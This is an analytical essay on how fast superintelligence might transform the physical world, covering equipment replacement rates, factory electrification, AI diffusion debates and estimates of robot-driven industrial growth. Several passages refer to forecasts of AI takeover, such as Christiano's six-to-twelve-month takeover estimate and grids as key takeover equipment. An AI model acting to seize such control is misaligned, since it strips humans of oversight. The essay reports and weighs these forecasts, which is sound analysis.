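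Nesov is trying to find the latest plausible date for superintelligence if nobody invents anything better than today's methods. He isn't predicting that it will take twenty years. In his replies to critics, he gives a 50% chance of a takeoff by 2032, before the slowdown in computing.

The delay depends entirely on learning staying slow. If someone found a way for a model to keep learning as it worked, without damaging what it already knew, today's chips might be enough for a takeoff. Nesov answers that researchers have been stuck on this problem for a long time and could plausibly be stuck for another fifteen years. But they have never had nearly this much money, or AI to help them, so their past failures are a poor guide to how soon they might succeed.

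Training could also come to need much less computing power. One critic pointed to the company Magic, which matched leading open models with half the computing power used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If algorithms kept becoming about three times as efficient each year, the thousandfold gain would take a little over six years and wouldn't require robots. A defender of the argument replied that more than 90% of such progress depends on having more computing power, so it would slow down too. If that is right, the objection is much weaker, but others in the discussion thought the evidence for that dependence was weaker than it looked.

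The scenario could also be too fast. If automated industry doubled every two years instead of every year, the last step would take twenty years and end between 2054 and 2059. So the claim that 2050 is almost certainly late enough depends on a growth rate that no large industry has sustained.

Nesov's order of events is also unusual. In his scenario, robots multiply the world's industry a thousandfold before superintelligence appears. His argument doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence, once it existed, would need twenty years to change the world.

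### Sudden software and slow machinery

If AI went from matching the best experts to superintelligence between January and June 2028, nearly every power station, lorry and chip factory in use in July would already have been in use in January. World output might still be growing at 3%. The takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's measure, but it would feel very sudden to the people who worked on it. An economist who called the change gradual and a programmer who called it abrupt would both be right, because the economist would be describing output and the programmer would be describing what AI can do.

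"Gradual" could describe the improvement of AI, the growth of the economy, the replacement of machines, or the loss of human control. Knowing whether one of these would be gradual doesn't tell us whether the others would be.

| View | AI's abilities | The physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2021 | Jump past a threshold | Hardly changes, then changes completely |
| Cotra's fast picture | Become vastly superhuman within months | Gains centuries of technology soon afterwards |
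| Cotra's slow picture | Accelerate together with robots and chipmaking | Becomes unrecognisable within years |
| Nesov's latest plausible case | Stay limited by slow learning until the 2040s | Industry grows a thousandfold first |
| No takeoff | May match experts soon | Changes at close to today's pace |

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that often go together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Someone can accept the first two and still think superintelligence will take decades to change how people live, as electricity and the internet did.

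Many people hold some version of the gradual view. Dean Ball combines early superintelligence with slow physical change. The LEAP panel's median forecast for growth in 2050 is too low for Christiano's slow takeoff, even in its scenario of rapid AI progress. Some people also expect the software to improve gradually. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, predicted a messy transition lasting years if not decades, because intelligence isn't always what limits the work. For example, a brilliant crane operator can't lift things faster than the crane can. The essay's author couldn't say whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research, a range that includes most of the positions in the table.

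But some people who have studied the question for years dispute the gradual view. Patel reports that Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not, and that even Erdil takes the possibility seriously. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord also finds an explosion credible, though his dates are later.

Christiano's view has shifted the most. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now sees AI on course for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. If a takeover happened that soon, AI would take control of an economy that was still doubling only every 25 years or so, much as Yudkowsky had described. Output could still double over four years before it doubled in one, in which case the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test.

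## Why replacing machines and buildings takes years

The usual argument for a gradual takeover is that AI needs physical equipment to act on the world, and equipment takes a long time to replace. The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), a newsletter, made a popular version of this argument in response to *AI 2027*. It accepted that AI might soon beat the best humans at everything that doesn't require a body, but doubted that such an AI could make robots as quickly as a company updates its software. Politics, budgets and paperwork would slow it down further.

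The part about equipment has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can change the physical world only through equipment, such as vehicles, machine tools and power stations.
2. Nobody designed most of today's equipment for AI to control.
3. Owners replace equipment when it wears out, or sooner if replacing it pays.
4. Most equipment lasts for many years, and replacing it early rarely pays.
5. AI will therefore spread through the physical world at the pace of ordinary investment, which means over decades.

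AI can also act through people by paying or persuading them, but people mostly work with equipment too. The speed of the change would depend on how fast owners buy new machines.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose that a fraction d of the old equipment retires each year, the total stock grows at a rate g, and everything bought from now on is AI-ready, meaning that an AI can run it without a human operator. After t years the old equipment has shrunk by a factor of e^(−dt), while the total has grown by a factor of e^(gt). Dividing one by the other gives the share that is still old, and the rest is new:

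new share = 1 − e^(−(d+g)t)

If equipment lasts 15 years on average, d is 1/15, or about 6.7% a year. The table shows how long replacement takes at different rates of growth. (The rates are continuous, so growth of 60% multiplies the stock by about 1.8 over a full year.)

| Growth of the stock per year | Purchases per year, as a share of the stock | Half is new after | 90% is new after |
|---|---|---|---|
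| 2% | 9% | 8 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 17% | 4 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 27% | 2.6 years | 9 years |
| 60% | 67% | 1 year | 3.5 years |

The top row is close to how a rich economy behaves now. In the bottom row, machines still last 15 years, but owners buy nearly eight times as many new ones each year, so the old ones soon make up a small part of the total. The claim that replacement takes decades therefore depends mostly on investment staying near today's pace.

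The 27-year figure in the top row also depends on how machines retire. In the formula, the same fraction of old machines retires every year, so a few survive for a very long time. If every machine instead lasted exactly 15 years, with the same 2% growth, half the stock would be new after about 7 years and 90% after about 13. Real machines retire in a pattern somewhere between these two, so the formula gives a fairly reliable time for half the stock but not for 90%.

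How soon AI has large effects also depends on how much of the stock has to change first. Even at today's pace, a tenth of the equipment would be new after about 15 months. If that tenth included the most productive factories or the newest weapons, the world could look very different long before most machines were AI-ready.

### How long equipment lasts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA, publishes the service lives it uses to estimate the country's stock of machines and buildings. Putting some of them into the formula with 2% growth gives these times:

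| Asset | Service life | Half is new after | 90% is new after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf software | 3 years | 2 years | 7 years |
| Farm tractors | 9 years | 5 years | 18 years |
| Metalworking machines in car factories | 14 years | 8 years | 25 years |
| Light trucks | 17 years | 9 years | 29 years |
| Airliners | 25 years | 12 years | 38 years |
| Factory buildings | 31 years | 13 years | 44 years |
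| Electricity grid equipment | 33 years | 14 years | 46 years |
| Power station structures | 45 years | 16 years | 55 years |
| Houses | 80 years | 21 years | 71 years |

The lifespan of even one kind of machine varies widely by industry. Metalworking machines last 12 years in the wood industry and 27 in steelmaking and other primary metal industries. An AI trying to change the whole economy would therefore have to wait much longer for some industries than others, unless it could speed up investment.

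The lower rows probably exaggerate the delay, because owners can change what is inside a building without knocking it down. A car factory replaces its machines about twice during the life of the building, and a household robot wouldn't need a new house. The grid and power stations are more of a problem, because AI and robots both need electricity.

Counting machines also overstates the importance of old ones, because machines lose value faster than they retire. In car factories, about 7% of metalworking machines would retire each year, but BEA estimates that their value falls by 14% a year. Half the stock would be new after a little over four years if measured by value, compared with eight years if measured by number of machines.

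These lives are all imprecise. For most equipment, BEA relies on industry studies from the 1970s to the 1990s, and the figure for new houses comes from a book published in 1963. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) points out that new technology shortens the lives of some assets by making them obsolete and lengthens others because newer models are better built. Cheap and capable AI would probably shorten lives much more than it lengthened them, because of how owners decide when to scrap a machine.

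### When it pays to scrap a working machine

The owner of an old machine has already paid for it, so replacing it early saves money only if buying and running a new one costs less than running the old one.

Suppose a workshop spends £40,000 a year running an old machine, mostly on the operator's wages. An AI-ready machine costs £150,000 and lasts 15 years. At 8% interest, buying it works out at about £17,500 a year. If running it costs another £25,000 a year, the total is £42,500, so keeping the old machine is cheaper.

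When the old machine breaks, the workshop must choose between two new ones. An ordinary machine, at £100,000, would cost about £11,700 a year to buy and £40,000 a year to run, or £51,700 in total. The AI-ready machine would cost more than £9,000 a year less, so the workshop would choose it. An owner can therefore sensibly wait ten years to buy a machine that is already the best on the market.

If the AI improves and the new machine costs only £10,000 a year to run, its full cost falls to £27,500, and the workshop should scrap the old machine at once, even if it bought that machine last year. The premise that early replacement rarely pays holds for modest improvements but not for an AI that removes most of the wage bill.

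Even if every workshop ordered a new machine in the same month, manufacturers would need years to fill the orders, and they would raise prices until some customers again preferred to wait. The limit would then be how fast factories could make machines, rather than how long the old ones lasted.

### The electrification of factories

Electric motors are the standard historical example of slow replacement. Before them, a steam engine or waterwheel usually drove a whole factory through long rotating shafts and belts. The horsepower figures collected by Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, make it possible to follow the change in the United States:

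| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Horsepower still driving machines without electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4% | 10.5 million |
| 1909 | 25% | 13.5 million |
| 1919 | 55% | 12.8 million |
| 1929 | 82% | 7.3 million |

Other estimates differ by a few points. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) puts the share at 10% in 1900 and 80% in 1930. Devine (1983) puts it at about 78% in 1929, only 45 years after electric motors first appeared in a factory. He considers this shift perhaps the fastest and most complete of the energy transitions he studied.

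The formula would have predicted a much faster switch to electric motors. Factory horsepower grew by about 4.4% a year between 1899 and 1929. If every purchase after 1899 had been electric and equipment had lasted 15 years, motors would have supplied half the power by about 1905, but they didn't reach half until about 1917. The prediction is too early because the formula assumes that all new equipment uses the new technology, while the right-hand column shows that factories were still adding steam engines and other non-electric drive in the first decade.

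In the 1920s, non-electric horsepower in factories fell by about 5.6% a year, which is what would happen if nobody bought any more of it and the existing equipment lasted 18 years. Once factory owners had decided to switch to electric power, the old technology disappeared at roughly the rate at which machines wear out.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that the slow start was largely because replacing a serviceable plant didn't pay. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, as large power stations and regional networks replaced generators in individual factories. Output in American manufacturing, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919 and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

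Most of the gain came from redesigning factories. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* explains that owners first used one large motor to turn the old shafts, then gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally gave every machine one. Without overhead shafts, a factory could have a single storey and a lighter frame, and its machines could stand in the order the work passed through them. Managers could also change one department without stopping the rest. Steam had also been slow to raise productivity a century earlier. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

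This history supports the gradual view, but electrification relied on people to work out how to lay out an electric factory, train engineers to build it and persuade the owner to pay. A superintelligence could do much of that work itself, for every factory at the same time. Construction would still take time, but owners might not take twenty years to make up their minds.

### Driverless taxis and AI chips

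Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows how quickly a physical use of AI can grow once it works. It was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California, although it now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it had roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing the news site Semafor).

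A fleet that grows fivefold in 14 months doubles about every six months. Americans own more than 250 million cars and trucks, so even 20,000 driverless taxis would be fewer than one vehicle in ten thousand. If Waymo's fleet kept doubling at that rate, it would reach a tenth of today's total in about 2033. By then Waymo would be buying more vehicles each year than the roughly 16 million that all American buyers purchase now. Growth at that rate is easy while the fleet is tiny, but it would become very hard once it required most of the car industry's output.

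Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, mainly because developers had to show that each version was safe before anyone would let it drive in harder conditions. Vehicle lifetimes had little to do with the long wait before 2026. The taxis are therefore evidence that AI is slow to reach the physical world, but not that the slow replacement of vehicles is the reason. They could also be a warning that the rollout may start quickly once the AI is good enough.

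AI chips are a better test of whether investment has to stay near its normal pace. If the stock of AI chips is growing as fast as investment in computing power, about 2.5-fold a year, half of the chips in use are less than nine months old. Companies bought them because they expected enormous profits, and would presumably invest in robots just as eagerly if they expected similar profits. However, robots have many more moving parts and a less developed supply chain.

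### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread slowly even where it needs no new machines. They set out this view in an essay and a newsletter, both called *AI as Normal Technology*. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will arrive "over decades."

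They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers improve what AI can do, companies turn those abilities into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage can only move so fast. Faster research speeds up the first stage but does little for the last, where change often requires many people to agree. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

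This is also why they don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence. The obstacles are largely outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Much of their disagreement with other researchers is about the present. They distinguish deployment, when people can use a product, from diffusion, when people have changed how they work. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users in 2025, but nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

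These figures are old by AI standards, and some of the barriers were trivial. For example, OpenAI dramatically increased the use of thinking models by having ChatGPT choose the model automatically. But the distinction still holds, because a report that most firms in an industry "use AI" could cover anything from one employee tidying up emails to a fully automated department.

### Who sets the pace

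The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and one widely used tool missed two thirds of cases. But a study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. They could type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether the plan had missed anything, without needing a committee, a contract or a training course. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

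Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that suggests doctors are much less bold. Most used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently differed in their questions or their respondents. Either way, doctors' use of AI shows that individuals can get around a cautious institution when the tool is cheap software, but not that a surgeon could bring a robot into the operating theatre the same way.

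Whether the boldest or the most cautious user sets the pace depends on the industry. If one law firm halves its costs with AI, its competitors have to follow or lose clients. But a country has only one air traffic control system, so no competitor can force a cautious operator to move faster. Electricity grids and water systems mostly lack competitors too, and they are among the equipment that would matter most in a takeover.

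The AI Futures Project's scenario requires early adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not by the whole economy. AI companies are already adopting AI, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. About half of the American government employees in a 2025 survey used AI at least several times a week. The reply is right that slow adoption by hospitals and builders wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion inside an AI company. But it doesn't show what would happen outside the company afterwards, and the AI Futures Project accepts that robots and factory conversions face more barriers.

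*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a more moderate critique, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually, but that this doesn't mean AI resembles past technologies or that ordinary policies will be enough. That seems right. A slow start, which electric motors also had, is evidence about the first few years.

### How long AI might take to spread

Scott Alexander estimates the delay in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10. He starts from the personal computer, which came into use in most jobs about 20 years after it would have been invaluable in them. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

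The main reason to expect a shorter gap is that AI could manage its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed technicians, special software and training for its staff. A capable AI could start connecting itself to a company's systems the day after the company signs a contract, and it could write the training course for employees.

Alexander thinks regulation is by far the best reason to expect a longer gap, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. But he notes that it has delayed Waymo by only about five years, and that many office jobs need no government approval. If AI does well in those jobs, regulators in other fields will have evidence to rely on.

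Alexander's ten years for AI to take over half of all knowledge work is about as slow as replacing half of all machines in eight years, even though AI needs little more than a computer to replace an office worker. So most of his delay comes from rules and habits, and the need for physical equipment would add to it in other jobs. A government that wanted AI to spread quickly could change the rules in a few months, but it couldn't build a power station that fast.

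AI could keep improving while it spreads. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI. He therefore expects, in most of the futures he considers, that superhuman AI will exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. The last companies to adopt AI could then get help doing so from a system far more capable than the one the first companies used, whereas forecasts of slow adoption usually assume that the technology stays roughly the same.

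### When more intelligence stops helping

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu expect gradual change for a different reason. They think physical work would limit what AI could achieve even if everyone adopted it at once. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare AI to a better brain for a baseball player. The player would hit more balls, but some would still be out of reach.

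Their model, in Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divides the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do remotely, and the physical sector covers work that requires a body in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. With equal weights for simplicity, total output Y depends on physical output P and intelligence output I:

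Y = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily one sector can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). When the elasticity is below 1, the economy needs both sectors, as a restaurant needs both a cook and a recipe. When it is above 1, more of one can make up for less of the other. In the table, both sectors start at 1 and only intelligence increases.

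| Intelligence output | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Total output, elasticity 0.7 | Total output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.0 | Unlimited |

In the left-hand column, unlimited intelligence only doubles the economy. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. The main version of their model assumes an elasticity below 1, based on research into how easily factories swap workers for machines. Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence output, and the middle column shows that a small increase raises the ceiling from two to five times today's output. The elasticity could also rise as technology turns physical tasks into virtual ones, as video calls did with many business trips.

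In the model, people move into physical jobs as AI takes over remote work. Their wages may rise at first because each physical worker has better intelligence to draw on, then fall as too many people share too few tools and machines. The paper therefore suggests slowing automation and investing in physical equipment in the meantime.

All the ceilings in the table assume that physical output stays fixed. If it doubles, so does the ceiling. The most important objection to the model, raised by a reader who commented on Körding and Marinescu's article, is that AI could design robots, and ways of making them, that would quickly multiply its influence on the physical world. The model shows convincingly that intelligence alone wouldn't produce explosive growth. But it assumes that physical capacity will grow slowly because it has in the past, and people disagree about whether superintelligence could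 speed up that growth.

Some evidence suggests that a superintelligence couldn't replace machines and buildings overnight. Körding and Marinescu report that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. Better management could shorten the time spent on permits, planning and late deliveries, but concrete still has to harden, and cranes still have to lift things one at a time. If AI cut the average to a year, a new factory would still take much longer to build than a new AI model.

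### Working with the equipment that exists

AI might not need to wait for new machines. Waymo, for example, buys vans from the carmaker Zeekr and fits them with computers and sensors. Computers already control many machine tools, warehouses and power stations, so owners could connect an AI by changing the software. A sufficiently dexterous robot could operate machines that still have levers and pedals.

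Retrofitting for AI could achieve much more than retrofitting did during electrification. Early on, factories used electric motors to turn their old shafts, but this took only slightly less energy than a steam engine, and the large gains had to wait for new factories. The steam engine was already fairly cheap to run, whereas an AI could save the operator's wages. In the workshop example, a £50,000 retrofit that cut running costs from £40,000 to £10,000 a year would pay for itself in less than two years. Spread over the 15 years it lasted, the retrofit would cost under £6,000 a year.

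Retrofits therefore seriously weaken the premise that existing equipment must be replaced before AI can use it. They do less to raise output, because even an AI that runs an old lathe perfectly can't get twice as many parts out of it simply by being twice as intelligent. The robots that would operate the old machines are also equipment, and factories would have to build millions of them. How quickly AI could raise production depends on how fast factories can make those robots and the machines that come after them.

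Control could change hands much sooner than equipment is replaced. An owner could put an AI in charge of a warehouse or power station that already runs on software and keep the existing equipment, which may be thirty years old and stay in use for another ten. The service lives in BEA's table don't track who runs the equipment.

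## How fast robots and factories could multiply

If a country doubled its number of factories today, it would not have enough workers to run them. Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit, because they could build and run factories that make more robots. Researchers call this feedback loop an industrial explosion. The most detailed estimates suggest that a fully automated economy could double in size about once a year using today's production methods. This would require robots far more capable than any that existed in December 2026.

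### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, divides the process into three stages.

| Stage | What it needs before it can start | Possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | AI that plans and manages better than people, cameras or sensors to watch the work, and workers who follow its advice | A one-off rise in output of about ten times |
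| Robots run the factories | Machines that can together do every physical job, including making more of themselves | Doubling in about a year at first |
| Much smaller machines do the building | The ability to design and control machines at a tiny scale, perhaps atom by atom | Doubling in weeks or days |

The tenfold rise combines three guesses. Better instructions would make each worker about twice as productive, better management would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. The management figure looks high, because in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces only about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant.

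In the robot stage, a network of mines, factories and vehicles would reproduce itself as a whole, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought estimated the first doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturers own buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they add each year, so reproducing those assets would take them about two years, or perhaps one under superhuman management. Second, a $100,000 robot that did the work of six people each earning $40,000 a year would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises that to about a year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

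Robots would also get cheaper as more of them were made. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed the same pattern, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. There would be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years, compared with nine years if costs did not fall.

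Forethought bases its top speed for the growth of robots and factories on how fast animals multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can multiply quickly, but a fly only has to make another fly, while an industrial economy has to make turbines, chips and everything else it runs on.

### Feedback through chips

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later and run more slowly than the software feedback loop. Physical jobs are more varied than AI research, and there is less data to learn them from. A company can also copy a finished AI millions of times almost at once, whereas building millions of robots would take years.

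Chips connect the two explosions. AI could design better chips, but chipmakers would need many months to adapt their factories and produce a useful number of them. Robots could also build more chip factories, though each takes years to build. Despite these delays, Forethought thinks the hardware loops are more likely than the software loop to keep accelerating. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, it puts the chance of this at 65% for chip design alone and 80% for chip production alone, compared with 50% for software.

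The odds are higher for chip production because twice as many robots can build twice as much, so each doubling takes no longer than the last even without new ideas. Any improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate, unless scarce materials cancelled out the gain. Software has no such guarantee, because ideas get harder to find. AI progress could therefore stall when the software ideas ran out and speed up again years later, once robots were building chip factories. Countries with strong manufacturing, such as China, would be much better placed in that kind of explosion than in one confined to American AI companies.

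### The maximum growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most thorough estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow. He used the US government's input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for instance, buys electricity, ore and machining. He also used tables of each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

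In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder divides the tables for 2017 into 398 industries. Their output has four uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx + c

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Industries use Ax as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g, and people consume c. Binder sets c to zero and looks for the mix of industries that allows the largest g.

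An economy would reach this maximum if it made only machines. For example, if every 100 machines make 70 new ones a year while 10 old ones wear out, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months. The stock can't grow faster because every new machine already either replaces an old one or adds to the total.

In the full calculation, machinery's share of output in the fastest-growing economy is about 16 times as large as it is today, and construction's is about four times as large. The maximum growth rate therefore describes an economy that has already shifted towards machinery and construction.

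The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as Binder adds each cost. In the wartime case, factories run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. Running without stops is a theoretical limit.

| Costs included so far | Wartime running | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
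| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

With all output reinvested, the economy doubles every nine months to 1.2 years. Binder expects a real robot economy's doubling time to fall in that range.

Replacing workers with robots would cost little. A robot running day and night for a year could do about $260,000 worth of work at $30 an hour, so a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise only from 11 to 18 months.

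The computing cost is harder to estimate. Binder assumes that a single server, costing $425,000 with its building and power supply, can replace more than a hundred workers. This assumption rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could plausibly be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If artificial workers needed a hundred times as much computing, each server would replace only one or two people and cost far more than the robots it controlled. Binder accepts that very inefficient AI could slow growth a lot, but he doesn't expect it to stay inefficient for long.

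A shortage of metals would make little difference, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is more of a problem, since building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the world's reserves. Switching to solar power with batteries, at costs projected for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, not counting any delays.

Consumption has the largest effect. The last row of the table assumes that people reinvest a little more than half of what the economy produces. Americans now consume about four fifths. If that continued and growth fell in proportion, output would double every four to six years, still much faster than the world economy's current 25 years. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 but one consumed half its output, the other would be producing about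 twice as much after two years.

### The effect of delays

A delay of a given length does more damage in a fast-growing economy. Let a be the amount of new equipment that each unit of equipment makes in a year, and let L be the delay, in years, before the new equipment starts work. Equipment that starts work today came from an economy that was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate is therefore

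g = a·e^(−gL)

Since g is on both sides, this is easiest to solve by trial and error. If a is 1 and L is half a year, setting g to 0.70 on the right gives e^(−0.35), which is also about 0.70, so g is about 0.70.

| Delay | Growth rate if a = 1 | Doubling time | Growth rate if a = 2 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8 months | 2.00 | 4 months |
| Half a year | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.13 | 7 months |
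| Two years | 0.43 | 20 months | 0.60 | 14 months |

With a two-year construction delay, doubling the productivity of the equipment raises the growth rate by only about 40%. Even equipment ten times as productive would take more than seven months to double. To achieve very fast growth, a superintelligence would have to shorten construction times as well as invent better machines.

The effective delay is about half the time it takes to build something, because materials go in gradually. Large American manufacturing projects take a little over two years on average, so their effective delay is about one year. If *a* = 1, that gives a doubling time of 15 months. Much shorter delays are possible even with human builders, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Ordinary construction times would slow an industrial explosion without preventing it.

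### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy makes few machine tools and hardly any capable robots, so it couldn't start growing at the maximum rate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder supposes that full automation becomes possible immediately and that a planner directs investment towards growth without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a long time to build.

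If construction delays average half a year and the economy saves half its output, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. If factories run around the clock with no delays, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Starting with very little investment would delay this less than one might expect, because an automated sector that doubles every year or so soon makes up for a small start. In a simpler model, investors put a fixed share of national output into such a sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if the share is 13%, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%.

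If robots could do every physical job by the end of 2032, then on Binder's figures electricity output would double by the spring of 2037 and reach four times today's level in mid-2039. If it then doubled every two years, it would be roughly fifty times today's level by the end of 2046. If such robots arrived in 2042 instead, output would barely have doubled by the end of 2046. So for the next two decades, when the robots arrive matters more than whether the economy doubles in nine months or in two years.

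These estimates all use the production methods of 2017. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that methods designed for robots would make growth considerably faster, which lowers his central estimate for the doubling time to four to eight months. A factory without people doesn't need offices or driver's cabs. Machines that last thirty years are a poor investment when the economy doubles every year, so cheaper ones that wear out sooner would be better. Some older methods might return. A steel mill of the 1940s used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robot workers were cheap.

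Better technology could speed up energy production, the tightest constraint, even more. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system whose parts last one year instead of 25. The system could produce enough energy to copy itself and the factories that make it in ten days to a month. It would need a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale. Binder doesn't conclude that the whole economy could double that fast, since robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels.

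### Possible bottlenecks

A calculation with a few hundred industries can miss a bottleneck inside one of them. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, a reader suggested advanced chips, which depend on complex factories and equipment with long delivery times. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary equipment to matter much, but acknowledged he hadn't looked at them in detail. The reader answered that extra spending might not expand the industry quickly, and that the bottleneck might appear only at the fourth doubling. This seems to be the most serious gap in the calculation. Robots could use simpler chips for many jobs, which would help, but nobody in the discussion worked out how much.

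Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that tasks machines can't do would restrain an explosion in growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before the supply of workers ran out. If production doubled every 14 months, that would take about five years, and he expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. His reply depends on people being able to learn the remaining job quickly, so it is weaker if the job takes ten years of training or legally requires a licence that few people hold.

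Another reader asked who would want all these factories and goods, since ordinary shoppers can't use a new car every other day. Others answered that governments might want weapons and the AI's owners might have huge projects of their own. If so, the speed of the explosion would depend partly on politics, because a peaceful and contented country might choose to consume its gains instead of building more factories.

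Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, concludes that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because Binder has calculated a good upper limit on how fast an economy could grow, but actual growth could be much slower.

### Robots in 2026

All these doubling times depend on machines being able to do every physical job between the mine and the finished robot. Binder gives two reasons to expect this soon after AGI. First, an AI that can do any remote job has already mastered planning, spatial reasoning and real-time control, which are most of the skills needed to operate a robot. Second, the hardware is already good enough, and robots have mainly lacked a competent operator. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with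 them.

This argument gained a good deal of support in autumn 2026, when general-purpose AI models turned out to be able to control robots. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Kai Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. On its fifth attempt, the model painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

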